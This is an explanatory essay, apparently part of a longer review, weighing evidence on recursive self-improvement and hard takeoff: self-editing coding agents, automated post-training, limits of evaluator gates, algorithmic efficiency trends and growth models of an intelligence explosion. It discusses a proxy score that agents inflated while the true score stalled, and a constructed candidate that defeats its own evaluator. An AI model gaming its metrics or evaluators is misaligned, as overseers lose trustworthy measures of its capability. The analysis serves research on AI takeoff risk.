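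People often cite this work as an impossibility proof. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, cite it under an earlier title and summarise it as showing that models degenerate if the share of outside data shrinks to nothing. The revised paper rejects that formulation as too strong. In its simple model, mixing in a share α of real data multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. Suppose the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. They shrink towards zero, yet after 99 rounds only a hundredth of the original error is left, and it keeps falling. If the shares shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never drops below half of what it was. So what matters is how much outside correction accumulates in total, and a system could rely on it less and less without degenerating. (The calculation leaves out the sampling noise that each round adds.)

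Zenil and colleagues call their thesis narrower than a universal impossibility theorem. They think a self-improving system needs "symbolic model synthesis", meaning that it builds explicit programs, equations or causal models and tests them against evidence or formal rules. A neural network that does this meets the requirement, and they accept that frontier developers have started to build such systems. Their argument therefore rules out an intelligence explosion by pure imitation, but not one by a model that writes code and runs it.

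### Revising answers

Language models can also criticise their own answers and try again, without retraining. Jie Huang and colleagues tested this in 2023 by asking GPT-4 to review and revise its answers to school maths problems. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89% after two, because it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. When the researchers used the answer key to stop it from revising answers that were already right, its accuracy rose to 97.5%.

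The answer key supplied the judgement that the model lacked, so the second figure is a poor measure of the model's own ability to improve. The models are also old, and Huang and colleagues only prompted them to reflect. Chen and colleagues describe later work that trains a model to solve and refine under the same reward, so the model practises refining. They also report that papers on self-correction without outside feedback have become rare. Nearly every new system they found checks its answers against something external, such as the results of running code or a search.

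### Agents that edit their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, published in 2025, modifies itself and checks the changes against outside tests. It starts with a simple coding agent, which is a language model plus the software around it (instructions, tools for editing files, and rules about when to stop). The agent reads records of its own failures, then proposes and writes a change to that software. The new version then attempts a set of real programming tasks. The system keeps an archive of working versions and chooses which one to modify next, favouring those with high scores. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on SWE-bench, a collection of bugs and feature requests from public software projects, rose from 20% to 50%.

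The agent rewrote itself, and the new versions did the next round of rewriting, but the underlying language model stayed the same. The system was learning to get more out of that model, and the test suites that graded it came from people who had already solved the tasks.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a flaw in how such systems choose parents. An agent that is good at fixing bugs can be bad at producing better agents. Wang and colleagues measured how well each system's method of choosing parents predicted an agent's long-term potential for improvement. The correlations were weak, between 0.27 and 0.44, for the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system.

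Their alternative, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, scores an agent by the share of all tests attempted by it and its descendants that they passed. Suppose agent A passes 6 tests out of 10 and its descendants pass 40 out of 100, while agent B passes 5 out of 10 and its descendants pass 60 out of 100. The older systems would favour A. The new one gives A 46/110, about 42%, and B 65/110, about 59%, so it is more likely to build on B. Its estimates correlated with long-term improvement at 0.63 and 0.78 on two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, it scored higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine with 2.38 times less computing time.

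Wang and colleagues then ran an agent that had developed with the small model GPT-5 mini on SWE-bench Lite, using the larger GPT-5 instead. It matched the best officially checked agent designed by people. This suggests that the system found something useful about how to organise a coding agent and did not merely exploit quirks of one model. The test is limited because its tasks come from the same larger collection as those used to develop the agent.

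The correlation is the more important finding for recursive self-improvement. A hard takeoff requires each version to be better at making the next one, and the benchmarks don't measure that ability. The only direct way to measure it is to let an agent produce descendants and test them, which takes far longer than running a test suite on the agent itself.

### An unattended training loop

Some recent systems also automate the training of the model. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model by itself. Post-training is the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful one. The team entered the result in a public Nvidia contest, where everyone tries to make the same starting model better at logic puzzles. The system scored 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and was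 eighth out of roughly 4,000 on 1 June 2026.

It worked in four rounds over several weeks. In each round, eight identical agents received copies of the same training setup. One reran the baseline to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change, such as a new mix of training data. Another agent looked up the contest's leaderboard and compiled a report with the results. A final agent used this report to plan the next round.

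The system also detected that one of its own measurements had become unreliable. Its agents had been using an internal test score to decide which changes to keep. In later rounds they raised that score to record highs of 0.93 to 0.94, mostly by improving on equation puzzles, where accuracy rose from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. But the leaderboard score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The system then looked for changes that raised the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal one.

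Shi and colleagues are generous in presenting this as discovery, as are Chen and colleagues in calling it the first field observation to suggest that a loop can escape from confirming its own errors. The system could detect the problem only because it had the leaderboard, an outside signal that it could not alter. People had also written fixed instructions for its planning, which said that the leaderboard was authoritative and that the gap between the two scores should serve as a check on the internal one. The agents did well to work out which changes followed, but they did not have to discover that their internal score could be misleading.

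People had also prepared and checked the setup from which every round started. The agents carried no memory from one round to the next, so only the written plan improved. The model they trained did not take over the research, so the system automated a large part of one step in recursive self-improvement but did not begin a second. The Amazon team has since run the system on models of 120 and 550 billion parameters. There were no human entries at those sizes to compare against, so these runs show only that the process can run to completion.

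Other attempts at automated post-training have done much worse. PostTrainBench, a benchmark on which AI agents train small base models, includes questions from AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest. The agents that *AutoTrainess* (2026) compares produced models that averaged between 0% and 3.33% on these questions. The base models averaged 1.67% before the agents trained them, and the versions their developers had post-trained averaged 29.17%.

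The gap is smaller on other skills. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, trained one of the base models to beat the developer's version on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, by 82.62% to 77.44%. The agent's model also came within half a point of the developer's at calling software functions. But it scored only 10% on AIME, compared with 53.33% for the developer's version, and its overall average was 41.18, compared with 63.75. *TrainExplorer*'s own agent scored 35.66 overall on one base model, where the best earlier specialised agent scored 31.91. The developers probably had much more data and computing power, so the comparison doesn't isolate the agents' skill, but it suggests that Amazon's near-tie with the best human depended partly on a well-prepared starting point and a single, clearly measured target.

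### Can an evaluator be perfect?

All of these systems depend on an evaluator, so it matters how good an evaluator can be. Zhang and colleagues had already argued that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof for the kind of automatic gate that self-improving systems use. The gate is a program that takes the current agent and a proposed replacement, and always returns yes or no.

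The proof imagines a very simple goal: an agent succeeds if it eventually outputs 1. Take a current agent p that outputs 0, and a gate that supposedly accepts every real improvement and rejects everything else. Now build a replacement q that works as follows:

1. q runs the gate on the pair (p, q), to find out whether the gate will accept it.
2. If the gate accepts q, q outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, q outputs 1.

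If the gate accepts q, then q is no better than p, and if it rejects q, then q is a real improvement. The gate is wrong in both cases, so no perfect gate exists. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

The gate can't meet even the weaker requirement of finding *some* improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one, because the list can include a candidate that checks whether the gate has picked it and fails if so. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

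The trick stops working if every test has a time limit. Suppose the gate runs each candidate for at most T steps and counts only what the candidate achieves in that time. q has to run the gate before it can misbehave, and this takes more than T steps, because the gate spends up to T steps running each candidate and has other work to do as well. q therefore runs out of time and scores zero, and the gate correctly rejects it. If the list of proposals is finite and there is a limit on how long each takes to generate, the gate can test them all and make no mistakes about the time-limited score.

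Real systems already work this way, so the theorem doesn't prevent people from building them. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the first part is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, published in 1953, and that nothing in their proof prevents self-improvement. The theorem also doesn't apply to a gate that consults a human. An engineer, or an AI doing an engineer's job, can also tolerate an evaluator that sometimes errs.

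The result about repeated updates is more worrying in practice. Suppose an agent can solve all four tasks in a test but takes longer than the time limit on each. Its measured score is 0 and its true score is 4. The next version solves one task within the limit, solves two too slowly and fails the fourth, so its measured score is 1 and its true score is 3. The version after that solves two tasks within the limit and fails the others, so both scores are 2. The gate accepts both updates because the measured score rises each time, but the agent has lost half of its ability, even though no program tried to cheat. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, but they would slow the process down.

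Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* that, with high probability, every self-edit a system accepts reduces its true error if two conditions hold. Each new version must beat the old one by a set margin on data the system kept aside, and there must be a fixed cap on how complicated a pattern the system can fit. The guarantee assumes that the data kept aside is a fair sample of the cases the system will meet. If the world changes, the system needs a new sample, which it cannot produce by editing itself.

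### Do gains follow the strength of the evaluator?

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and think that the systems with the most reliable evaluators show the most self-improvement. They call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. They rank proof checkers as the most reliable evaluators, followed by tests that run code, learned judges such as another language model, and finally the model's own confidence.

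Several results suggest that a system has trouble improving from its own output without outside information or checks. In one benchmark, instructions written by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while instructions that language models wrote for themselves made no measurable difference. When a model's reward depends on its own confidence, training reinforces the mistakes the model is most confident about. AlphaEvolve, the Google system that found savings in the company's own computing, automatically scores every candidate program.

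Other results in the same survey don't fit this pattern well. One study trained models on code with a reliable pass-or-fail reward, and their success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, so a good evaluator is not enough. But a model also improved at writing code by training on its own samples with no checker. Such gains may come from bringing out abilities the model already had, and Chen and colleagues say it is still unclear where these gains stop.

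The ranking also doesn't separate the evaluators from the subjects they are used in. Proof checkers and test suites exist mainly for mathematics and programming, so part of the pattern may reflect those subjects. And a proof checker guarantees that a proof is valid, not that the model that wrote it is better than the last one. The survey blurs this distinction when it says that systems with formal verifiers can go on indefinitely without accepting a false improvement.

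Still, the weak end of the ranking matters most for a hard takeoff, because an AI that improves AI has to choose which research to pursue. The survey describes a test of this on 1,099 research proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions that human reviewers had rated for soundness. All twelve frontier models tested were too optimistic about the proposals, and the test's designers concluded that the models could not yet be trusted to screen proposals alone. Mahoney's claim is most plausible for this sort of judgement. A system that cannot tell in advance which ideas are good can still try them, but then it has to run an experiment to judge each one.

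## Can better software do the work of more hardware?

Self-modification adds no hardware, but it can greatly reduce the number of operations a task needs. For example, a program that looks for a name in an alphabetical list of a million by reading from the top makes half a million comparisons on average. Checking the middle name, discarding the half that can't contain the target, and repeating takes about 20. A computer using the first method would have to be 25,000 times faster to match that. The hardware half of the objection therefore depends on how large such savings are in AI and whether they can continue without new chips.

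### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations, then finds a method that reaches the same performance with a quarter as many. If it uses all 10²⁵ operations on the new method, its effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵, because the old method would have needed that many operations to match the result. If it also triples its chips, its effective compute is twelve times what it was.

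*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much software and hardware each contributed from 2014 to 2023 to progress in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Better methods improved performance by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while the physical compute used for training grew about a million-fold. Together, these equal a 22-billion-fold increase in compute, or about 34 doublings, of which 20 came from hardware and 14 from software.

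Software has kept pace with hardware in some older fields too. Ho and colleagues describe a test of SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Researchers ran solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better software were worth roughly as much as two decades of better hardware. But progress varies widely between algorithms. In a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms, between 30% and 43% improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size, and many did not improve at all.

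### How fast is AI software improving?

One way to measure progress is to track how much training it takes to match an old model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The 700-fold figure appears in a footnote without a source, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

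For the 2024 estimate, Ho and colleagues instead fitted an equation to results from 231 language models. The equation predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of text it was trained on and its publication date. When newer models did better than their size and data would predict, the researchers attributed the difference to better algorithms. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency rose nearly 3-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to efficiency gains of about 5-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

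The two causes are hard to separate with this method because newer models also tended to be larger. The total of 22,000 comes from extending the yearly rate over the whole period, and no model in the data matched another while using even 10,000 times less compute.

A later paper from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives a higher figure of about 6-fold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. They used three families of Meta's LLaMA models to estimate how much the score rises with compute when the method stays the same, since the models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. They attributed the gains that compute could not explain to better algorithms.

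That number is very uncertain, because each family contains only four models and the result depends heavily on how steeply the score rises with compute. The LLaMA 2 models imply gains of 4-fold a year, and the LLaMA 3.1 models imply 20-fold. The full range is from 1-fold, which would mean no progress, to 50-fold.

The central estimate is that algorithms alone would add about 0.3 points a year to the capability score if training compute stayed fixed. The best models have been gaining about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so software would account for a little over half of the progress. The 2024 paper attributed only 5% to 40% of the improvement to algorithms. The estimates may differ partly because that paper left out everything developers do after pre-training, such as teaching a model to reason at length before it answers.

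These rates seriously weaken the claim that useful computing power comes only from new hardware, but they are still far below what a hard takeoff needs. At 3-fold a year, a system with fixed chips gains less than 10% in effective compute each month, and at 6-fold about 16%. The rates also reflect the work of thousands of human researchers who ran experiments on a growing stock of chips, so they don't show how fast a program could improve on its own.

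### One faster task

AI systems have already made some of these savings. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up one routine used in training its Gemini models by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. The routine must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even making it infinitely fast would have cut the total by only about 5%.

Anthropic has reported much larger speed-ups. It gives its new Claude models code that trains a small language model and asks them to make the code run faster. The speed-up was about 3-fold in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026. This is strong evidence that the models have become better at this kind of programming. It does not mean that training Claude became 52 times cheaper, because a company's engineers have usually already made the obvious improvements to its real training code.

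Cunningham and colleagues give a simple model of why gains from improving one component fade. In it, training has two necessary parts that each take 50 units of resources, and AI can improve only the second. A 52-fold gain reduces the second part to about 1 unit, so the total falls from 100 to 51. That is slightly less than a 2-fold improvement, and further work on the second part can't push it past 2-fold. After this initial spurt, progress stalls unless the AI starts improving the first part too. Some components also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

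Easy improvements can run out even before a component reaches its limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment with NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small GPT-2-like model as quickly as possible. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding more, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence of where progress levels off.

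### Do software gains need larger computers?

The yearly estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, so a method that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for a giant one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it fails for the most important improvement.

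They began with a small modern transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They undid its improvements one at a time, for example by restoring an older way of marking word order, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual savings gives a 21.7-fold gain in efficiency over the networks that came before transformers, but the measured gain was only 7.9-fold.

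Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for changes they had not tested, such as better training data, which brought the total gain to about 76-fold. The 2024 paper had found a 22,000-fold gain over roughly the same period, so a factor of about 290 remained unexplained.

To find it, they compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained both types at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They then subtracted 1.9 from each loss. This was their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The remaining loss was proportional to C^−0.093 for transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is the compute used in training.

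The small difference between the exponents has a large effect. To halve its remaining loss, a transformer needs about 1,700 times as much compute and an LSTM needs about 31,000 times as much, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times the compute of a transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times to reach 2.5. At the scale of models from 2017, when researchers invented the transformer, the advantage was about 77-fold according to the fitted curves. However, a transformer without the improvements that came after 2017 had a similar exponent, 0.089, so those improvements save about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

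A second improvement also grew in value with scale. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more training text. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use about five times as many parameters and less than twice as much text. Two years later, DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. Kaplan's rule wastes little compute at the sizes he studied, but the waste increases as models grow. At 2023 scale, correcting the rule cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7.

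Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to about 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers improved efficiency 352-fold, correcting Kaplan's rule 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, within a factor of 6.5 of the earlier estimate. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total, counted in doublings. At 10¹⁶ operations, all the decade's innovations together may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over ten years.

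So what looks like a steady stream of new ideas may be mostly two ideas that became more valuable as computers grew. Gundlach and colleagues show that yearly rates of progress can then mislead. In a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design, efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Since the series includes no new inventions, the apparent progress comes entirely from the larger computers.

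This revives much of the hardware objection. A system that rewrites itself on a fixed set of chips cannot count on improving 3-fold or 6-fold a year, because some of that rate came from hardware growth. It may also have trouble recognising the best ideas, since a method that helps only at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test.

#### How secure is the finding?

Cunningham and colleagues say this work shows "conclusively" that past progress favoured large scales. That seems too strong. The largest models in the experiments used around 10¹⁷ operations, so the figures for 2023 extend the curves by a factor of about 100,000. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to a quarter in either direction would put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, instead of 3,360, even if the curves still matched the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations. The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage,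 because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs.

The GPT-2 figure is also hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic reading. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs cannot explain any of the 700-fold fall since 2019. The savings also did not need larger training runs, because matching GPT-2's loss takes less compute each year. Both results could be right if most of the fall came from better data or from improvements after 2023, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Even then, software would have improved a great deal at a modest scale.

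A new idea can still help on existing machines even if its value depends on scale. If all growth in computing had ended in 2017, the transformer would still have provided about a 77-fold gain by these estimates, but that gain would have stopped increasing automatically.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of the problem with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to a million, adds nothing, because the better algorithms need more compute to be of use. Under this formula, even a brilliant AI researcher with a fixed data centre would soon be unable to increase capability by improving algorithms.

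Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers *because* their computers kept growing. A company that expects to have several times as many chips next year has little reason to look for methods that make the most of the chips it has now, and without big computers it could not have tested the methods it did find. An AI with a fixed supply of chips would have every reason to look for algorithms that use them better, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is a reasonable argument that better software could make up for limited hardware, but it depends on algorithms that nobody has found yet.

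### What does more effective compute buy?

Even if better software can multiply effective compute, the extra compute may not improve a model much. Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known scaling law for language models, a formula for how loss falls as training grows. In their fit, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, and a hundred times cuts it by 21%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much. A system with fixed chips whose algorithms became three times as efficient every year would need more than twelve years to halve its loss.

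The factor of a million is so large partly because Kaplan's team did not subtract the part of the loss that no model can remove. With that part subtracted, the transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained still needed about 1,700 times as much compute to halve the remaining loss.

Chess programs show a similar pattern. As a rule of thumb, each doubling of computing power adds a roughly constant number of rating points, often put at 50 to 70, although the gains shrink at the very top, where most games end in draws. If a program starts on one computer and each doubling adds 60 points, the first doubling requires one extra computer and the tenth requires 512.

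But the same gains can look quite different when measured by game results. A lead of 60 points, from one doubling of computing power, gives a player an expected score of about 59%. Ten doublings multiply computing power by about a thousand but the rating lead by only ten. That 600-point lead still gives an expected score of about 97%, so the weaker player almost never wins.

Returns for language models can also look better when measured by results, so whether they are "steeply diminishing" depends a lot on the measure chosen. In Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper, a model's capability score rises by about 0.39 points each time training compute grows tenfold. The paper also relates this score to the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people, and finds that each extra point multiplies that length by about 40. Together, these figures imply that ten times the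 effective compute lets a model handle tasks about four times as long. This is a rough calculation, because the three LLaMA families give values from about 3 to 5.5 and the fit covers mostly tasks in programming and similar fields. Still, a change that lowers the loss by 11% may raise the limit on task length from one hour to four.

### Small differences with large effects

The writer Ramez Naam used diminishing returns to argue against a hard takeoff. He said that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. If the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of that intelligence, then an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself, and self-improvement would stall. With twice the team's ability, the AI could handle twice the difficulty, which corresponds to √2, or about 1.4,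 times the team's intelligence, and 1.4 is 70% of 2.

The essayist Gwern replied in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the 70% figure makes no sense taken literally, because the AI could "design" an equal by copying itself. Gwern also argued that Naam's calculation holds resources fixed, whereas an AI might get more computers. That second reply is weak against the objection considered here, since it relies on the AI getting hardware from outside.

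Other replies concern software alone. Results about how hard a problem is usually describe exact answers in the worst case, but people rarely need an exact answer or a method that handles the worst case. Finding the shortest route through many cities is an intractable problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. These results also leave out constant factors. One program can run a thousand times faster than another even if their running times grow equally steeply as the problem gets larger, and that difference may decide which problems each can solve in practice.

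Gwern's most interesting reply is that even diminishing returns can have large consequences. In 2016, the best chess program had a rating of about 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's peak was about 2882. That gives the program an expected score of 94% in a single game. If every game has a winner, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time, because it would rarely lose three games out of five. Similarly, an investor who beats the market by 1% each year can end up far richer than everyone else because the gains compound. Small improvements also make a large difference in any long task where one mistake ruins the whole job. A worker who makes such a mistake in 1% of steps finishes a hundred-step job 37% of the time, and halving the error rate raises this to 61%.

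Brains are a broader example. A human has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat. Humans control the planet and cats do not, even though each extra neuron probably added less ability than the first ones did.

These examples are convincing evidence of what a modest lead can do once somebody has it, but they are much weaker evidence of how quickly an AI could build that lead. A chess program gets its 94% against an opponent whose strength stays the same, and an investor's extra 1% takes decades to become a fortune. An AI that improves itself has to keep finding new improvements, and if each one is harder to find than the last, being slightly better than human researchers may not be enough to keep up the pace. Gwern's argument therefore gives reason to think that a smaller improvement would be dangerous, but it leaves open whether an AI could make that improvement in weeks on the chips it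 already has.

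## When do gains from self-improvement compound, and when do they fade?

When an AI does AI research, each improvement gives it more research capacity but also uses up one of the easier discoveries, leaving harder ones. Progress speeds up if the extra capacity outweighs the extra difficulty, and slows down if it doesn't.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) sketches three ways this could turn out. In one, the "intelligence fizzle", returns are logarithmic. Suppose an AI puts a million units of thinking into improving itself and gains the natural logarithm of that number, about 13.8 units. If it adds those units to the original million and tries again, its return rises by only about 0.00001, so the loop has effectively stopped after one turn. A company in such a world might build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann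 and find that it wasn't worth the money, because the easy discoveries are gone and a million copies achieve only a little more than one.

In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, returns are just large enough to keep growth going, as they have been in the world economy. AI speeds up growth gradually, and no single system contributes more than a tiny share of progress. Yudkowsky associates this view with the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted an economy that doubles every one to twelve months.

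Yudkowsky's argument for an "intelligence explosion" starts from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence does not seem to have become exponentially harder to find. Humans also could not reinvest their discoveries in faster neurons or larger brains, whereas an AI could. The evolutionary evidence is thin because it concerns how hard intelligence was for natural selection to produce, and an engineer's difficulties may be quite different. The scenario also goes beyond self-modification, since the AI buys or steals computers.

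Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the same idea as a ratio, with intelligence rising at a rate equal to "optimisation power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimisation power is design effort weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort the next unit of intelligence takes. If a system twice as intelligent supplies twice the effort and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom also considered a case where growth is faster than exponential because recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so that a system twice as intelligent is also twice as easy to improve.

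In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad reports how fast intelligence grows in this case. In Bostrom's model, it doubles within 7.5 months, has risen a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. These figures assume that the developers and the system contribute equal effort at the start, and that the developers alone would have doubled the system's intelligence every 18 months.

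Bostrom expected recalcitrance to fall on the basis of Moore's law. He supposed that capacity had been doubling every 18 months on roughly constant effort, so each doubling added twice as much capacity as the last for no more work. But Thorstad cites economists who found that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. A useful model therefore has to allow for research that gets harder.

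### The growth equation

Economists already had one. In 1995, Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research improves technology. Let A be the level of technology, which here means the efficiency of AI software, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which A rises, and δ is a constant for how productive researchers are. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and represents duplication, meaning that people working at the same time partly repeat each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) represents ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate halves when A quadruples.

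With a fixed number of human researchers, growth keeps slowing. Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to a growing population, which supplied more and more researchers.

AI changes this because the researchers are themselves software. If a data centre can run 1,000 AI researchers and a discovery halves the compute each one needs, it can run 2,000. So AI labour equals compute times efficiency, or L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

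dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With hardware fixed, everything on the right except A is constant, so the shape of growth depends on the growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β. Better software raises p by supplying more researchers, and harder ideas lower it. Progress accelerates in percentage terms if p is above one, which happens exactly when λ is larger than β. (Papers use the letter r for p in some cases and for λ/β in others. Both pass one at the same point but otherwise differ. From here on, r means λ/β.)

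In this model, A measures efficiency, so the researchers grow in number but not in intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, because an AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But the equation could also overstate the explosion, because it assumes that research needs only labour, when AI researchers also need chips for their experiments.

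### How fast is accelerating growth?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the condition with AIs that write research papers. One AI writes a paper a month, and after two papers its efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and mathematically, continuing the pattern gives infinitely many doublings in the first eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up if it gets less than twice as hard each time the workforce doubles, and slows down if it gets more than twice as hard.

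In the growth equation, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes six months, which Eth and Davidson estimate is roughly the present pace. The vertical asymptote is the time at which the formula gives an infinite value.

| Growth exponent p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a 1,024-fold gain | Vertical asymptote |
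|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 7 years | none |
| 1.0 | the same | 5 years | none |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 3 years 9 months | after 7.5 years |
| 1.6 | 34% shorter | 17 months | after 18 months |

Nobody expects software to become infinitely efficient. The asymptote only marks a date by which the equation must have stopped describing reality.

A growth exponent above one is not enough for a hard takeoff. At p = 1.1 progress accelerates forever, but the gain after a year is slightly more than fourfold, compared with slightly less than fourfold at p = 0.9, so an observer would have trouble telling the two apart. Even at p = 1.6, where the time to reach the asymptote is only about three times as long as the first doubling takes, outsiders would have more than a year to notice.

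The length of the first doubling matters as much as p. If it took a week instead of six months, software with p = 0.9 would improve 1,024-fold in 14 weeks, even though each doubling would take longer than the last. So a hard takeoff doesn't require p above one if automation makes research fast enough at the start.

Eth and Davidson expect a large jump at the start. The chips used to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, a number they expect to rise to many millions. They guess that full automation would cut software's doubling time from about six months to one or two. If it fell to one month, every time in the table would be one-sixth as long, and the asymptote for p = 1.6 would be three months away. They also work through a case where progress fizzles, with each doubling taking 35% longer than the last. If the first doubling took one month, software would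 still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

Ho and colleagues' 2025 figures imply that a model with ten times the effective compute can handle tasks about four times as long. At that rate, a thousandfold gain in training efficiency would raise the limit on task length from one hour to about 64 hours, or eight working days. That would be a remarkable change in a few months, but it would not make AIs "vastly superhuman" unless their number and speed made up the difference.

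### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody can yet measure p for AIs that do all their own research, but past research by humans gives some evidence about r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. If efficiency doubled fourteen times while total research doubled ten times, r would be 1.4.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made such estimates for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), and Eth and Davidson rely on them. The last two columns below come from the formula p = 2 − 1/r, which assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1).

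| Software | Central estimate of r | p if λ = 1 | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 | 19% longer |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.09 | 6% shorter |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.29 | 18% shorter |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 1.38 | 23% shorter |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.71 | 39% shorter |

Linear programming is a method for finding the best plan under simple constraints, such as the cheapest mix of ingredients for animal feed. The figure for reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, concerns how much experience a program needs.

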